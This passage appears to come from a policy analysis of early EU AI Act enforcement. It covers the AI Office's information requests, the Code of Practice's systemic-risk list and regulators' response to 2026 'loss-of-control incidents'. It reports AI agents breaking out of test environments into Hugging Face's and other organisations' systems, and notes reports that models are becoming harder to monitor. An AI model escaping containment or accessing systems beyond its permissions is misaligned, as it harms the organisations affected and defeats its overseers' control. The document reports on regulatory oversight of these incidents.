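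The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release. These subjects come from duties in the Act and the Code, and none of them required the AI Office to decide which risks belong on the list.

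The AI Office then turned to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face, which had told the Code's drafters that loss of control was speculative, was one of the first companies affected by what the Commission now calls "loss-of-control incidents".

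The Commission's use of "loss of control" fits the Code's broad definition better than the narrower one in the 2025 edition of the Report, because the companies do not appear to have lost control permanently. A company could therefore cite the Report to argue that it never lost control as the Report defines it, but this would not help it much under the Code.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of the Euronews report, experts doubt that the Act applies because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

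Recital (a) of the Code gives the official some support. In it, the signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risks during a model's development as well as after its release. But a recital in a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that lawmakers exempted.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, changes to their risk assessments, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

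This is the clearest case so far of outside scientists influencing how the AI Office applies the rules. They acted as members of an EU body responding to recent incidents, and the Commission's account does not mention the Report. The Report is an annual review and came out five months before the incidents, so it could not have described them.

The AI Office, too, was learning of incidents late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said in early November that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese business news site ECO, quotes her as saying investigations could follow. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty over the incidents.

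### Prospects for a new risk list

The Commission does not appear to have announced any revision of the Code's four compulsory risks by early December 2026. In a speech in Dublin in October, Virkkunen named loss of control, biological weapons, mass manipulation and cyberattacks as the risks to prevent, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). Her list is almost identical to the Code's, so she showed no sign at that point of wanting to change it.

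In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urged the Commission to enforce the existing rules fully, including by issuing fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about themselves.

In November, the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, elected a critic of the list, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, as one of its two co-chairs. She had argued in 2025 that assessing risks to fundamental rights should be compulsory. The Forum can only advise. At its November meeting, members were considering AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their work.

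The automation of AI research may be more likely to return to the list. It was a separate risk in the first draft, before the drafters merged it into loss of control. The Scientific Panel discussed AI systems that improve themselves at its special meeting in October, and the AI Office included the automation of AI research in a survey of recent developments that it presented to the Forum in November. If the AI Office made it a separate risk again, the Report would be only one possible reason, alongside the AI Office's survey, the Panel's advice and the events of 2026.
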